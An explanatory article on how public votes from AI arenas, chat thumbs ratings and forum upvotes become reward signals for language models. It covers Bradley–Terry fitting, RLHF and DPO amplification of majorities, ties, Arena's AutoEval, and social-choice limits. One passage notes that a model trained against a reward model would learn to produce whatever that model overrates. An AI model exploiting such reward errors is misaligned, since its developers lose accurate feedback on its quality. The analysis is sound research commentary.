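# Public Votes as AI Training Data: Aggregation, Noise and Manipulation

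## Where public votes enter the making of an AI model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The program predicts the next word, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights. The trained program is fluent but not yet helpful, and may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. Everything the developer does next to turn it into a usable assistant is called post-training, and most human judgements enter at this stage. Some judgements come from people the developer pays. Others are public votes, which anyone can cast, such as a visitor to a comparison website, a user who clicks a thumbs-up or a forum reader who upvotes a comment.

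Developers need these judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The usual unit is therefore the pairwise comparison, a vote for the better of two answers to the same prompt. The vote only ranks the two answers, so both may be wrong.

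Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons into training in two stages. The developer first trains a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people will like the answer. This model is trained to score the winning answer in each comparison above the losing one. The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human voters in this second stage, scoring a large number of answers they never saw, and its errors affect the training.

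Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers can also combine the two methods, as LMArena (now called Arena) did in an experiment. It collected 128,000 answers to 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model made by Meta, and had nine reward models each pick a preferred answer to every prompt. It then used DPO to train nine new models, one on each set of picks, and used 12,190 public votes to find out which of them people liked best. Other set-ups use public votes as training data.

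### Where people cast them

The best-documented votes come from arenas, websites where a visitor types a prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. The best-known arena is Arena, which began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025 and was called LMArena until January 2026. Its public leaderboard ranks models by a score computed from their wins and losses.

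In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because the site also offers a chat mode with no voting. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the number of votes at just over 10 million, probably by mistaking the number of monthly users for the number of votes.

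The company earns its money from the developers whose models it ranks. Since September 2025 it has sold them detailed analyses of how their models fare with its visitors. By June 2026 these sales ran at $100 million a year, although customers pay by use and The Next Web notes that the income is not recurring in the usual sense. In October 2026 UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported that Arena had raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation. Design Arena, one of the smaller arenas, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, as estimated by the market-research firm Sacra. AI laboratories pay it for private evaluations and for the preference data itself.

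France runs an arena of its own. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital directorate, opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024, because models see so little French: Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, cite Meta's figure for its model Llama 2, 0.16% of the training text. The founders wanted to make French data available for training language models while respecting copyright. They also wanted to show the public that models differ, carry biases and use electricity. By 7 February 2026 the site had drawn more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. (The vote count is a little soft, since one passage of the paper seems to fold in reactions to single messages.)

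Anyone can vote on compar:IA after ticking a consent box. The site requires no account and offers no payment or badges. The operators do not ask for age, profession or education, so they cannot say whose preferences the votes record or reweight the votes to match the population. Termignon and colleagues take the absence of rewards as a sign of spontaneous engagement. This is only partly convincing, because some pupils may vote only because a lesson calls for it. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the operators expect more than 1.5 million students to reach it in 2026 through PIX, a national platform for digital skills.

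compar:IA stands out for how much data it publishes. It releases three open datasets: the conversations, the votes on whole conversations and the reactions to single messages. Before release, a filter removes the roughly 5% of conversations in which it detects personal data.

Chat products also collect votes from their own users. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. Some products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, as ChatGPT has done. Outsiders have to guess how many such votes exist. Termignon and colleagues say only that proprietary systems "likely" gather large volumes of interaction data, which smaller developers, academics and public bodies generally cannot get.

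Forum upvotes are older than chat assistants, and most people who cast them were not judging AI. A Reddit user may upvote a comment because it is funny or because he agrees with it. On Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, upvotes raise the ranking of answers that readers found useful. Researchers can turn vote totals into comparisons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 comparisons from Reddit, each between two comments on the same post. A comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher, since earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

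### What developers do with them

The simplest use of votes is to choose between finished models. A developer can place several candidate versions on Arena under codenames, wait for the votes and release the one voters prefer. The votes don't change any model's weights, but they can determine which model the public gets. Arena's *FAQ* presents this as a benefit to visitors, whose feedback can influence which models go forward.

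In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models from 42 providers, using 2 million battles from between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a small group of providers could test many variants privately and release only the best, under a policy that LMArena had not disclosed. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena put the resulting gain in score at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It also defended helping providers find their best model. The two sides disagree about fairness and the size of the gain, but both accept that votes help decide which version is released.

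Since July 2026, Arena has been able to score a model before anyone has voted on it. Its AutoEval tool casts votes automatically, using a reward model trained on millions of visitors' comparisons, and produces a ranking in under an hour. In Arena's own test, a reward model trained on votes up to the end of April 2026 scored models released later, and the resulting ranking correlated with the human one at above 0.98. Arena recommends the tool for drawing up a shortlist from a large pool of candidates. Arena therefore does use public votes to train a reward model, but that model's stated purpose is to score and select models rather than to train them.

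It is less clear whether the laboratories train their own models on Arena's votes. Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. Under LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a provider testing an unreleased model received the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and could ask for early access to data containing its own model's answers. Under the current rules, Arena (2026) still shares conversation data from such tests with the provider to improve the model. In a press release, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that use its evaluations for improvement.

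None of these documents shows that a specific laboratory trained a model on specific votes. A developer could use the conversations to find its model's weaknesses and fix them with other data, without training on any votes. Still, there are reasons to presume that some developers do train on them. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and under the sharing rules providers receive answers from their own unreleased models. Arena's chief executive has also said that his company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that sell human labelling for post-training.

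Public votes may have shaped the special version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard in April 2025. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the platform described this version as customised to optimise for human preference, but it did not specify whose preferences Meta used.

compar:IA set out to supply training data, and there is limited but direct evidence that people use its data that way. Of the 778 people who had asked for access to its datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 25 answered a survey in October 2025, and eight of them (32%) said they used the data for model training. The licence limits this use because it allows answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, to be used for analysis and evaluation but not for training. A comparison is of little use for training without both its answers. Proprietary models make up 29 of the 104 on the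 site, so if it drew pairs evenly from that list, nearly half of all comparisons would include at least one proprietary model.

Developers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and in-product comparisons themselves, so they need no sharing agreement. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its workbench for developers, covers thumbs ratings, written comments and preference votes, and allows the company to use all of them to develop its machine-learning technologies. The policy establishes permission and purpose, but it is not evidence that Google has trained a model on this feedback. Lambert writes that some applications train future models on the votes, while others only use them to compare models. He says the image generator Midjourney trains on which of several pictures a user selects. A thumbs rating applies to one answer and doesn't compare it with another, but Kahneman–Tversky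 Optimisation, a training method for single labelled answers, can use it directly. OpenAI has acknowledged that it used a reward signal based on thumbs ratings in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

Forum votes have their clearest role before post-training, when developers choose which text to train a model on. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI gathered about 8 million web pages by following links from Reddit posts that had earned at least three karma, Reddit's net count of upvotes. Meta, preparing the text for its first Llama model in 2023, sorted Stack Exchange answers by score, highest first. Both companies used the votes to filter or order text, not as a reward, and the voters did not know they were helping to prepare training data for a language model. Few developers now describe their training text in such detail, so how far they still filter it this way is mostly a matter of presumption.

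### Unpaid voters and hired annotators

Public votes have not replaced hired judges. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data behind the most popular models. His example of a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. Specialists cost more. Mercor, which supplies them, charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. Arena's voters are unpaid, though laboratories pay Arena for private evaluations.

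Hired annotators also follow long instructions that the buyer and vendor have agreed on. These cover difficult cases and set out what should count most when, for instance, helpfulness and caution conflict. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Arena gives visitors a single line of guidance, to pick the answer that best fits their needs, so two people can vote in opposite directions on the same pair of answers and both be right about their own needs.

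Public voting platforms also know less about who their voters are than data vendors know about their paid workers. A vendor has to know whom it pays, although payment records don't prove that the person paid did the work. A buyer who finds a bad batch can also complain to the vendor. compar:IA keeps only short-term session identifiers. LMArena's earlier policy listed Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many voters, among its security concerns and said that it planned to add optional logins.

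The platforms present the lack of pay as an advantage. LMArena claimed in June 2025 that its votes are of high quality because they come from genuine interest, and that its visitors include experts whom no labelling firm could hire. Although paid annotators have a reason to hurry, curious visitors have no reason to be thorough, and Termignon and colleagues concede that some of their own visitors may not read both answers before voting. Neither side offers a measurement to settle which group judges better.

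Developers still want the public's votes, and the price is only part of the reason. Visitors bring their own prompts, and by LMArena's count around 70% of those in any month are new, so a developer cannot prepare for them in advance. The prompts differ somewhat from everyday ones, since people on an arena tend to test the models and to keep confidential work off a site that may publish what they type. Vendors would also struggle to find enough people to match the volume of public votes. At one minute a vote and Mercor's lowest rate, 82 million votes would cost $82 million.

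The lack of a rulebook, supervision and identity checks causes problems in the data. Voters who apply different standards disagree, and a total hides the disagreement. Voters whom nobody trains or checks make mistakes, some random and some biased in the same direction, such as towards longer or more confident answers. A site that identifies visitors only by browser session has trouble telling a thousand people from one person with a thousand sessions, so an organised group with an interest in the outcome can sway it.

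## How votes are turned into a reward

Training requires a score for every answer, but a pairwise vote only records which of two answers won. Developers usually convert votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. Arena uses the same formula to rank AI models.

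### From wins to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model every answer has a score, and the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Under the formula, an answer's score lead is the natural logarithm of its odds of winning, so the lead can be calculated from the win rate. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, its lead is ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575. Arenas report scores on a scale taken from chess, on which every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten. One unit of score is about 174 points on that scale, so A leads by about 100 points.

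With only two answers, the win rate settles the matter. A leaderboard has hundreds of models that meet in different pairings, and there the software has to search for the set of scores with the highest likelihood, meaning the probability that the formula would produce exactly the votes people cast. For the pair above, the logarithm of the likelihood is

64 ln P + 36 ln(1 − P),

where P is the chance of a win that a given lead implies. A lead of zero gives −69.3 and a lead of 2 gives −84.7. The maximum, −65.3, lies at P = 0.64, which is again a lead of 0.575. A hundred votes don't fix the lead very precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29 to 171 points. With 10,000 votes in the same proportion it would run from 93 to 107.

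The assumption behind the formula is a strong one. Suppose B in turn beats C by 64 votes to 36. The model then puts A 200 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 76% of their votes, even if nobody ever compared the two. This lets a leaderboard rank models that have never met. It also means that no set of scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. (When voters have different tastes, the ranking can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival a voter ranks below it.)

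Chatbot Arena at first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' scores after each game. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) notes that Elo has a setting for how far a single win or loss moves the ranking, so the order can depend on a choice unrelated to the votes. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), such running updates never settle on the true scores, while a fit to all the votes at once does, if true scores exist. The current leaderboards use such a fit, computed with LMArena's open-source *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can rerun the calculation on the votes the company has released. The software also reweights the data to treat models with few battles fairly, and can adjust for an answer's style.

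### From voted pairs to unseen answers

A model on a leaderboard collects thousands of votes. A single answer often gets just one, and the answers that a language model writes during training get none. A reward model therefore has to work out the score from the text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction. The developer takes a language model that has already learned to follow instructions and adds a final layer that outputs a single number. For each vote, training then adjusts the weights to reduce

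loss = −ln P(winner beats loser),

with P from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model already puts the winner 0.575 ahead, the loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.45. If the voter chose the other answer, the loss is −ln 0.36 = 1.02, and the correction to the weights is larger. Added up over all votes, the loss is the log-likelihood of the previous section with its sign reversed.

The reward model can score new answers because it uses the same weights for every answer. A correction that raises the score of one clear explanation also raises the scores of other texts that the network represents in a similar way. Suppose 100 visitors each vote on a different pair of answers, one with a worked example and one without, and 64 choose the worked example. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the reward model will end up scoring worked examples about 0.575 higher, although no pair received more than one vote.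 The model picks up accidental patterns in the same way. If the winning answers also tend to be longer, extra length will raise the scores of later answers, whether or not voters liked the length.

Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted votes unchanged. A reward of 3 for a poem and 2 for a tax calculation therefore doesn't show that the poem is better.

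Reddit votes give some idea of how well this generalisation works. The Stanford researchers who built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset trained a language model with about three billion weights to predict which of two comments Reddit users had scored higher. It was right on 72–73% of pairs from posts it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% across subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. The researchers warn that predictions will be poor when the training and test topics are unrelated, such as cooking and cars. A reward model therefore works better on new answers about familiar subjects than on new subjects, so a developer who wants a general assistant needs votes on a wide range of prompts.

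### From a reward to a changed model

Simply making high-scoring answers as likely as possible would be risky, since the language model could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a number called β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. For any reward, the best possible result has an exact form:

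new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers to the prompt, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For the two answers that split the vote 64 to 36, if the old model wrote each half the time, the new odds favoring the majority's answer are exp(0.575/β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 1.78 to 1, so the majority's answer makes up 64% of outputs, the same as its share of the votes. At β = 0.1 the odds are 315 to 1, and it makes up about 99.7%. The table gives the results for other majorities, also from equal starting odds.

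| Majority's share of votes | Share of outputs at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 64% | 64% | 99.7% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In practice, developers usually set the penalty to a small value, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that if a developer removes the penalty, the model gives only the majority's answer, even when the votes split 51–49.

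These shares assume perfect training, and real training runs may stop well short of that. They also depend on the starting odds. If the old model produced the losing answer ten times as often as the winning one, the winner's share would be only 15% at β = 1, but still 97% at β = 0.1.

Whether the amplification does harm depends on why people disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues say, for example, that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can filter out random error. Human raters in the dataset they used disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of that may be noise. On a matter of taste or politics, however, the same calculation nearly eliminates a view that a third of voters hold. A developer cannot tell from a 64–36 split alone whether it reflects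 error or a real difference of opinion. Slocum and colleagues propose a separate control for variety. One of its settings reproduces the vote shares in theory, but in their experiments performance was best somewhere between that setting and the standard one.

DPO rests on the same formula, which is why it can do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + β ln Z.

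The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels. The developer can then use the language model's own probabilities in the loss for each vote. DPO has the same target as RLHF, so it amplifies majorities in the same way.

### How upvotes became pairs

Forum votes need an extra step to become a reward, because a reader who upvotes a comment hasn't compared it with a specific alternative. The two best-documented conversions are several years old, so they are evidence of what was possible then, not of what laboratories do now.

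*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, scored each Stack Exchange answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number. It added 1 if the asker had accepted the answer, and set the score to −1 if the vote total was negative. An answer with 7 upvotes scores 3 and one with 15 scores 4, so acceptance is worth about as much as a doubling of the votes. The logarithm and rounding also remove small differences, so 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7. For each question, Askell and colleagues drew two answers with different scores and labeled the higher-scoring one better, skipping questions that had no such pair. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

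Askell and colleagues first trained a reward model on the forum pairs and on Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. The model then needed fewer human comparisons to learn a new task. They also tried a simpler version of the data that only marked one text in each pair as good and the other as bad. Starting from that version gave about 5% better accuracy after 500 comparisons on the new task, and 2% better after 5,000. Their explanation is that a reward model has to unlearn a forum's detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently. If they are right, the model learned a general sense of quality from the upvotes that was useful in other settings, but the exact order of the answers was specific to the forum.

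For Reddit, Askell and colleagues took two comments and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. That favours whoever posted first, a head start that the Stanford dataset offsets with its rule on posting times. If a comment from noon ends with 80 points and one from nine o'clock with 50, the pair goes into the dataset. If the scores are the other way round, the researchers leave the pair out. (One line of the dataset's description states the time order backwards. The definition of the recorded time difference, which is never negative, makes the intended rule clear.)

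The researchers also required at least 10 points for each post and 2 for each comment, took no more than 50 comments per post, and chose 18 subreddits where people value answers for being helpful. These rules can't remove every distortion. Reddit shows everyone the running score, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so later voters are partly copying earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and contains between one and ten million pairs.

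### What a bare winner leaves out

All these methods reduce the evidence to a winner and a loser. Lambert notes that almost everyone trains this way, even when annotators used a graded scale, so "much better" and "slightly better" count the same.

Vote totals disappear too. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, take an example from the Stanford dataset, a thread about reducing the sugar in recipes. Four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary training treats 15 against 14 as exactly the same kind of result as 101 against 9. Their method, vote-based preference optimisation, replaces the certain win with an estimated probability:

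target = (v1 + c) / (v1 + v2 + 2c),

where v1 and v2 are the two vote counts and c is a constant that works like c extra votes for each side. With c = 1, the 101–9 pair gets a target of 0.91, the 14–9 pair 0.6 and the 15–14 pair 0.516. The extra votes matter most when there are few real ones, so a single vote to none gives 0.67 instead of 1.

The target also changes the score lead at which the loss is lowest. For a single pair with a target of 1, there is no such lead, because a larger one always reduces the loss further. With a target of 0.91, the best lead is ln(102/10) = 2.3, and with 0.516 it is only 0.06.

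In their tests on the Stanford data, Cho and colleagues compared each trained model with the version from before preference training. GPT-4-Turbo, an AI model, judged the comparisons, with no human judges. On Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, vote-aware DPO won 57.1% of comparisons on a general set of prompts and plain DPO won 55.9%, a gap within the margin of error. On LLaMA 7B the figures were 55.4% and 32.7%, but most of that gap came from avoiding a failed run, because plain DPO had made the model worse than it was before. A simpler method that softens every target by the same amount, without using the votes, reached 52.1% on LLaMA. The best version of that method was about three points behind the vote-aware one on LLaMA and about five behind on Pythia. These gaps are a fairer estimate of how much the vote counts helped.

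The formula for the target also fits Reddit imperfectly. It treats 101 and 9 as votes for the two sides of one contest, but a reader could upvote both comments or see only one. The method would suit an arena better if many visitors voted on the same pair of answers, but visitors write their own prompts and most pairs get a single vote.

Discarding ties distorts the result in a different way. Suppose that of 100 visitors, 49 choose answer A, 21 choose answer B and 30 declare a tie. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, A has 64% and leads by 100 rating points. If the developer drops the ties, A has 70% of the remaining votes and leads by 147 points. The answers look further apart because the data no longer include the people who saw little difference between them.

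Developers drop ties because adding them to ordinary DPO, which requires a winner, can make the trained model worse. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 only on pairs with a clearly better answer. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of including ties on translation and summaries. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic quality scores as a tied pair. Adding such pairs to ordinary DPO made the model worse. They then replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with two older extensions that give ties their own probability, so that a tied pair pulls the two scores together. With these extensions, adding ties no longer made the model worse. The translations were no better than those from training on clear pairs alone, but the model stayed closer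 to its starting point. These ties were artificial, and human ones may behave differently. The case for including ties is stronger for ranking. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports that modeling ties explicitly fits the votes from Chatbot Arena significantly better.

Even a method that keeps ties loses information, because a formula based on score differences treats a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two useless ones.

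### AutoEval, a reward model in current use

AutoEval, the automatic voting tool that Arena launched on 30 July 2026, uses a reward model of the kind described above, which scores one answer at a time. To rank a new model, Arena first draws real prompts from its live site, along with the two answers visitors received to each. The new model then answers each prompt, and its answer replaces one of the original two. Next, the reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a fractional vote. If the new model led by 0.575, it would get 0.64 of a vote and its rival 0.36. Finally, Arena combines these votes with the human votes on all the other models and calculates the leaderboard scores in the usual way.

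The fractional vote records the margin between the two responses, which a human click does not. Arena also says it has to model ties explicitly in training, because treating every comparison as a win or a loss wastes information.

AutoEval's reported accuracy is high. Besides the correlation of above 0.98 with the human ranking, Arena checked head-to-head results among more than 40 models. AutoEval picked the model with the higher human score over 90% of the time when the scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 apart. These gaps are small, since a 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes.

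There are reasons for caution. Arena ran the test itself, on its own visitors' prompts, and it sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. A correlation across many models is also high when the models differ widely in quality, even if the order at the top is unreliable, and Arena says that models within 5 points of each other are indistinguishable. The test used only models released after April 2026, so if it preceded the launch, it covers at most three months of new models. Arena describes human preferences as a moving target, so the reward model will need fresh votes to stay accurate.

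The more serious limit for anyone training on such a reward is that 0.98 describes averages. A model's ranking pools many answers, so errors on single answers can cancel out, but in training each answer's own score affects the weights. Arena reports that its reward model predicts single human votes 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models acting as judges, but a developer can't work out from that margin how often the reward model is wrong. The models in the test had also presumably not been trained against this reward model, and a model that had been would have learned to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

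Arena has since moved from scoring to training, at least for images. On 2 October 2026 it reported that it had post-trained image generators with a reward based on 5 million of its visitors' votes, combined with a second reward for meeting explicit written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. This is direct evidence that public votes can change a model's weights and make it more popular with the same public. It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the votes and how much from the written criteria.

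## What the total hides when voters disagree

Even if every visitor to an arena reads both answers carefully and votes honestly, the votes will still conflict, because one visitor wants a short answer and another wants the full reasoning, or because the prompt is about politics and they disagree. A reward model gives each answer only one score, so training has to turn these conflicting votes into a single ranking. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, worked on this problem long before language models existed. Their results apply here because scoring the answers also ranks them.

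### Majorities that go round in circles

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described how majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three people who rank colours. Ana's order is red, blue, green. Bob's is green, red, blue, and Carla's is blue, green, red. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. This Condorcet cycle leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

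Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that takes complete rankings of at least three options from two or more voters and always returns one collective ranking. He set three demands:

- If every voter ranks A above B, the collective ranking must do the same.
- The collective order of A and B may depend only on how voters order those two, and not on where they place C. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
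- No voter may be a dictator, whose preferences settle the result whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all three. A developer who wants one score per answer therefore has to give up at least one of them, and Bradley–Terry fitting violates independence.

If three voters rank three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle. But a language model can write a huge number of answers to a prompt, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows, even with only three voters. They also prove that some reward matches the majority on every pair unless there is a cycle. Condorcet winners become rare too. With three voters, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional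 to the square root of the number of answers, and with many voters it is almost inversely proportional to the number itself.

These proofs assume that voters' rankings are partly random, and that the weights favouring some outcomes over others stay within fixed bounds. Nearly all real voters rank a clear answer above gibberish, so the results probably overstate the problem for ordinary prompts. A cycle among bad answers does little harm, since a well-trained model rarely writes them. The lack of a Condorcet winner among the good answers matters more, and is most plausible where people want different things.

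### Reward learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the training data, such as the voter's identity. The paper proves that when hidden context makes votes conflict, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count, here the average share of votes that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, an equal chance for every pair to come up, and a reward function that can give any option any score.

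The likelihood is highest when each option's predicted average win rate equals its real one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so an option with a better average must get a higher score, even if it loses to a particular rival.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five voters. Two rank the colours R, G, B and three rank them B, R, G. With two points for a first place and one for a second, R wins with 7 points, while B gets 6 and G gets 2. Yet B beats both R and G head-to-head by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner. B is also the first choice of most voters.

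If every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G. The table compares the votes these scores predict with the actual votes.

| | R against B | R against G | B against G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share for the first colour | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Predicted share | 58% | 82% | 78% |

The averages are right, since R wins 70% of its votes in both rows. The individual predictions are all wrong, and the prediction for R against B has the wrong winner. R's lead is only 0.31, but when the penalty in RLHF is weak, even a small lead is enough for R to make up most of the output. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 2,048 artificial votes drawn from this electorate. After RLHF, the model answered R almost every time.

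Including G changes the winner, although all five voters rank G below R. When the researchers removed G from the data, B won, as three of the five voters wanted. Given Arrow's theorem, this failure of independence is expected. In practice, an answer's score depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

The result also depends on how often voters see each pair. In the five-voter example, B overtakes R once voters compare those two more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about cycles. If the data on Ana, Bob and Carla lack the comparison between green and red, red comes out on top, and if they lack the one between red and blue, blue does. Nothing ensures that comparisons in an arena or a forum are evenly spread across pairs, so the scores follow the exact Borda order only by luck.

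*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a later result, by Xiao and colleagues in 2025, showing that RLHF does respect Condorcet winners if a single person judges each comparison, as usually happens on an arena. This is probably because an answer that wins every pairing then has a perfect record, so no rival can have a better average. But that answer is a winner only among the recorded votes, so the result doesn't ensure that the wider public's favourite wins. In the five-voter example, the one person who compares R with B has a 40% chance of being someone who prefers R.

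### Votes without strength of feeling

Besides majority support, an answer can be judged by whether it does voters the most good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to university and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. If 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, the votes go against it four to one. Suppose the information lowers each richer user's welfare by 1 unit and raises each poorer user's by 20. Including it then adds 3.2 units per user on average, but the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

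The Borda order matches average welfare if hidden differences between voters affect every option in the same way, as independent noise would. Otherwise the two orders can differ, even when a majority prefers the option with higher average welfare in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the welfare order, because a click does not record how much the voter cares. They also warn that a rule that follows strength of feeling can let the people with the most extreme views decide the result.

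*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare voters can lose this way. It defines distortion as the highest achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the trained model delivers, for the electorate where that ratio is largest. If the best answer would give voters an average of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model delivers 0.2, the ratio is 3.

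In their model each voter follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula with a common level of decisiveness, here called k. (They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.) At k = 5, a voter who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a voter who values them at 1 and 0 does so 99% of the time. If each voter casts one vote, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

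(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

At k = 5 this is about 2.5, so in some electorates voters get only about 39% of the welfare they could have had.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF amounts to a Borda count. For large k, its distortion is then at least about k, twice the unavoidable minimum, and at most of the order of k². With a limit on how far the model may move, the distortion can grow exponentially in k, and if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, it has no bound. DPO has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the equivalence with Borda for the reward alone, so RLHF may be worse than their result suggests once the second stage of training is included. Errors in the other scores probably begin to matter because the limit keeps the model from simply switching to the top answer.

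All these figures are worst cases from constructed electorates. Nobody appears to have measured distortion on real arena votes, and doing so would be hard because the votes don't include the welfare figures the calculation needs. In the classical theory, where voters always pick the option they like better, distortion grows with the number of options. More encouragingly, it does not in the model used by Gölz and colleagues, where voters sometimes pick the option they like less. The resulting split in the votes carries some information about how much people care.

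A developer can at least find out where a single score hides a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the votes favored the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness votes and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness votes. The share fell to 53% when the two sets were combined, which revealed the conflict.

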